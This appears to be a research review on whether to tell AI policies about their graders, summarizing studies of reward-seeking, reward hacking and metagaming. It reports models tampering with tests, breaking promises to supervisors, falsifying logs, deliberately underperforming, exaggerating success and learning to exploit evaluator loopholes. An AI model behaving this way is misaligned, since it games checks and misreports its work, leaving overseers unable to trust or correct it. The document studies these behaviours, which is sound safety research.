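Evaluation-conditioned training tells the model how good the evaluator is, while inoculation tells it that the flawed behavior is allowed. Inoculation works with a single flawed source, but after training the developer has to rely on whatever the model does by default. With evaluation-conditioned training, the developer can ask for something better than the default, but needs evaluators that differ in known ways. Harris and colleagues did not compare the two experimentally. As with inoculation, a user can ask a model trained with their method for the flawed behavior. Their arithmetic policy accepted more wrong sums when the label described a more suggestible evaluator.

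These experiments also required someone to know about the flaw beforehand. The labels stated each evaluator's bias or suggestibility, and most of the inoculation prompts described the particular fault in the data. If every judge overrates alliteration and nobody has noticed, the labels won't include it, and the policy will learn to alliterate for all of these judges and probably for the ideal judge too. Ensemble disagreement has the same limit, because it can't reveal errors that all the reward models share.

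With a general permission to hack, the developer may need to know only that some hack is likely. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, points out that the paper's prompts assume the developer knows how the model will hack, whereas Anthropic found that general prompts work well in reinforcement learning when the policy generates its own answers. Labels could in principle require even less knowledge by describing where a reward came from and leaving the policy to infer the flaws. A label such as "hurried crowdworkers will judge this poem" might be enough for a model that has read about crowdworkers. Harris and colleagues did not test this, because their labels described the flaw directly. A policy that can infer its judge's flaws could also exploit them, as some frontier models do.

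Neither method gives the policy a measured uncertainty for each output. The suggestibility label comes closest because it is a number that varies by prompt, but the researchers chose that number and built the reward from it. A developer with a real reward model would have to estimate it, with some error. Timing is also a problem, because reward models can disagree about a palindrome only after the policy has written it, but the policy receives its label before it starts. The label can therefore indicate that the judge is unreliable on unusual verse forms, but the policy could receive a measurement for a particular poem only between drafts. Robot policies that take beliefs or confidence levels as inputs avoid this problem because they receive new evidence after every step.

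## What frontier models do with beliefs about their graders

In the experiments with evaluator labels, researchers wrote a description of the judge and trained the policy to use it. Frontier models can form beliefs about their graders without one, and some act on those beliefs even against their developers' stated wishes. This is the main evidence against telling a policy where its reward comes from, though the same experiments provide some evidence in favour.

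*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor after deployment. A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking. For example, a policy that rhymes because rhyming poems used to score well is following a habit if it would keep rhyming after learning that its judge now dislikes rhyme, whereas a reward-seeking policy would stop.

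### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes by fine-tuning it on artificial news articles, memos and transcripts, a technique that Jose and Stastny also used. The documents describe what various parties prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model has no example to imitate.

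Teaching the model one party's preference at a time didn't work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it adopted the style. A helpful model might similarly assume that users share the grader's preferences.

The researchers therefore teach each model two conflicting preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer explicit loops. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the gap is

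$$R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually convert each rate to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They repeated this for two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling. The grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU law, which served as a control. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference, with the total length matched across parties.

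To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, because the original model already favoured the grader and pleasing users was the least well learned of the three preferences.

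### The o3 checkpoints

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from the part of its reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities. None had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first checkpoint and the last, compared with each other party. The estimated probability of an increase was above 99.9% in each comparison. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was uneven across tests, and on one that combined programming with ethical dilemmas, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown in the grader's favour was only 17%.

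Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a case where honesty conflicts with completing the task. The model needs a tool to finish a programming task, but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
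| Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in another test, where the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

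In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it stayed honest, and broke its promise without telling the user. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

An earlier study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), used similar documents. According to Højmark and colleagues, it taught models what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly.

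If a policy like the late checkpoint is told, truthfully, that its grader checks only whether the task is finished, it could neglect everything else. Adding a statement of what the developer really wants might not prevent this, because the documents in the first row of the table included such a statement.

### A belief that made the model more honest

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it was given any documents as it did after it learned that the grader rewards task completion. Nearly all of the 78-point difference therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That belief made a mostly dishonest model mostly honest in this test, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. Perhaps the late checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewarded finished tasks, a natural guess after so much training on code that had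 to pass tests.

Information about the grader can also improve behaviour. Suppose a grader penalizes broken promises, but the policy assumes the grader checks only the code. Correcting that mistake could make the policy more honest before it receives any penalty.

Part of the improvement may have come from the subject of the documents. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made these topics more salient to the model. But both sets covered the same subject, so this can't easily explain the difference between their effects.

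The improvement also depends on what the model believes about its grader. A model that keeps its promises because it expects a grader to check them might stop if it concludes that nobody is checking. And a developer can't maintain the improvement for long by describing a better grader than the one in use, because further training would reinforce whatever the actual grader scores highly.

### Reward hacking and sensitivity to the grader

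Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the originals the same documents about coding style. On short Python tasks, the gap for list comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three rivals, was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to tamper with tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

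Quotation marks and error handling showed the same trend on these tasks, as did most results on the other tests. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise test, where the estimates were very uncertain.

The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the reward-hacking models had apparently learned something more general than a single exploit. A policy that has begun to exploit its reward may therefore also be the one most likely to misuse a description of that reward. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting can partly limit the spread of reward hacking's effects.

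The researchers suggest measuring the gap during training as a possible early warning. A sudden rise might indicate that the grader was rewarding something the model recognized as unintended. They have not tested whether this works.

### What safety training changes

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, compares the o3 checkpoints with the model that OpenAI released, which had also received safety training. The post uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as hidden tests that the task never mentions. In one of its tests, the model can avoid an unwelcome consequence by deliberately doing badly. In another, it can falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task.

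| Test | Metagaming: late checkpoint | Metagaming: released o3 | Misconduct: late checkpoint | Misconduct: released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Deliberately doing badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Between the late checkpoint and release, metagaming nearly disappeared in one test, hardly changed in another and more than doubled in the third. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop happened because the model learned to be honest for better reasons or because it stopped writing such thoughts down.

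Safety training may not prevent models from later reasoning more about the reward process. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes an earlier post in which researchers also saw this increase after giving safety-trained models further capabilities training, though they had not studied it in depth.

### From fine-tuned beliefs to a label in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs by fine-tuning on about 20 million tokens rather than using an evaluator label, partly because a capable model may not believe what a prompt claims about its grader. In transcripts they selected, one model chose the style users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

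But a statement in the prompt can also affect a model's answer as directly as a fine-tuned belief. In another selected transcript, the user asked for an odd number while attached data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. These cases don't show how often a model would believe a label, ignore it or treat it as a test. In evaluation-conditioned training, by contrast, the labels came with matching rewards or example answers, so the policy could learn to rely on them.

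Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks. The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents in its reasoning more often than the early one, which could explain part of its larger response. When the researchers counted only answers that recalled the documents correctly, the grader's advantage over its rivals still grew during training. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 tests.

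The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The researchers also point out that an influence they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might outweigh the grader.

The documents described definite preferences, and none gave the grader an error rate or mentioned disagreement between graders. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether to tell a policy how uncertain its reward is. A policy that maximizes its expected score would use an error rate mainly to estimate the chance that the grader will miss misbehavior. Suppose honestly admitting failure scores 0.5, while breaking the promise scores 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader notices. Breaking the promise then has the higher expected score whenever the policy estimates that the grader notices less than half the time.

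| Policy's own estimate of how often the grader notices | True rate | Choice without the information | Choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | honest | breaks promise |
| 30% | 80% | breaks promise | honest |
| 30% | 40% | breaks promise | breaks promise |

Accurate information therefore does harm when the policy overrates its grader, helps when the policy underrates it, and changes nothing when the policy's estimate and the truth fall on the same side of one half. In this example, a developer deciding whether to disclose an error rate first has to find out what the policy already assumes.

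### Learning to predict an undescribed evaluator

A policy can form such estimates without being given a description, because it can learn from its scores. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed this process in open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on programming contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with deliberate loopholes, and a complete test program supplied the gold reward. The policy's input contained only the problem, without the hidden tests or a list of loopholes.

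At various checkpoints, the researchers showed the model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the evaluator would accept it, and why the evaluator might accept a wrong one. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for signs of the same abilities in the model's written reasoning and internal activations.

The models' answers to all three questions improved before hacking became frequent. The models got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting the evaluator, and then at reasoning about loopholes. Meanwhile, the proxy pass rate climbed to 86%, but the gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. In an example from the paper, the model at step 40 submitted a program that fooled the tests and judged it correct. By step 140, it judged that such a program didn't solve the problem but predicted that the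 tests would accept it.

The ratings also predicted later hacking, as checkpoints that rarely hacked but gave highly rated answers went on to hack often. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the gold reward partway through training, hacking became rare but the ability remained, and hacking returned quickly once they restored the proxy. When they closed some loopholes, the models moved to others that still earned reward. Removing the activation patterns associated with the three abilities reduced hacking and preserved most of the models' coding accuracy, which suggests that the abilities help cause hacking rather than merely develop alongside it.

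The questions mentioned an evaluator, so they show what a model can work out when asked, which may be more than it considers on its own. Beigi and colleagues also point out that a model that can predict what the tests accept can use this ability to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the user. They didn't compare policies with and without a description of the evaluator, so we don't know how much sooner an informed policy would begin to hack.

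### Unprompted reasoning about graders

Developers have found frontier models reasoning about graders that no prompt had mentioned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety and capability report published in May, describes early training snapshots that speculated about what a grader would check. In most of these cases, the model was operating ordinary software on a nearly bare computer.

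In one case, the task was to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem. Anthropic found no clear instances of such open speculation in the final model, which also misled users about its success less often than earlier models did.

Some reasoning about graders may never appear in a model's text. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of the same model's training episodes, translated some of the internal activations into short descriptions, and had a Claude-based classifier look for thoughts about grading. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such thoughts even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Anthropic calls this evidence preliminary and doesn't trust the method to give a precise rate.

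The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also describes the rates of reasoning about being graded as significant. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, though this may have come partly from legitimate attention to what a task required.

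By September, openly written thoughts about graders were common in some kinds of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, excluding prompts that mentioned grading, such thoughts appeared in most long programming episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly constant during training. In environments meant to teach good conduct, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

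Models often think about a grader without exploiting it. Anthropic believes most of the flagged episodes involved no exploitation. On a large family of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 obtained reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were much more common, at roughly 20% of episodes in a related comparison, although some of the flagged behaviour may have been acceptable in context. Anthropic also found that around half of its computer-use environments encouraged hacking or left it possible, and temporarily removed those environments from future training runs.

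Explicit reasoning of this kind seems rare after deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent conversations inside OpenAI with its programming agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The model did not show awareness that it was in deployment in any of these cases.

The beliefs behind this reasoning can be wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model might correctly recognize a safety evaluation but wrongly conclude that it rewards obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones. A developer who tells the model nothing about the grader leaves it to act on that guess. If the grader in fact rewards refusing dangerous instructions, telling the model so would correct the mistake, but it could also make the model's refusals depend on whether a grader is present.

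### Habits that don't respond to information

Some behaviour that looks like reward-seeking doesn't depend on a belief about the grader. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes left over from training. One of its examples is a Claude Opus model that exaggerates its success. The author can easily get the model to agree that the user dislikes this, but it continues. If it were adapting to what it thought would please the user or a judge, it should have changed its behaviour.

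In the discussion below the essay, a co-author of the contrastive study objects that there is evidence of many models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The essay's author agrees that this happens in some situations but disputes how much of the models' everyday misbehaviour it explains. The o3 experiments measured sensitivity to beliefs in particular coding tasks, so their results are compatible with both views.

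A policy that flexibly pursues reward may become more or less honest when the developer describes its grader. A reflex would persist with or without that description, so removing it would require different training.
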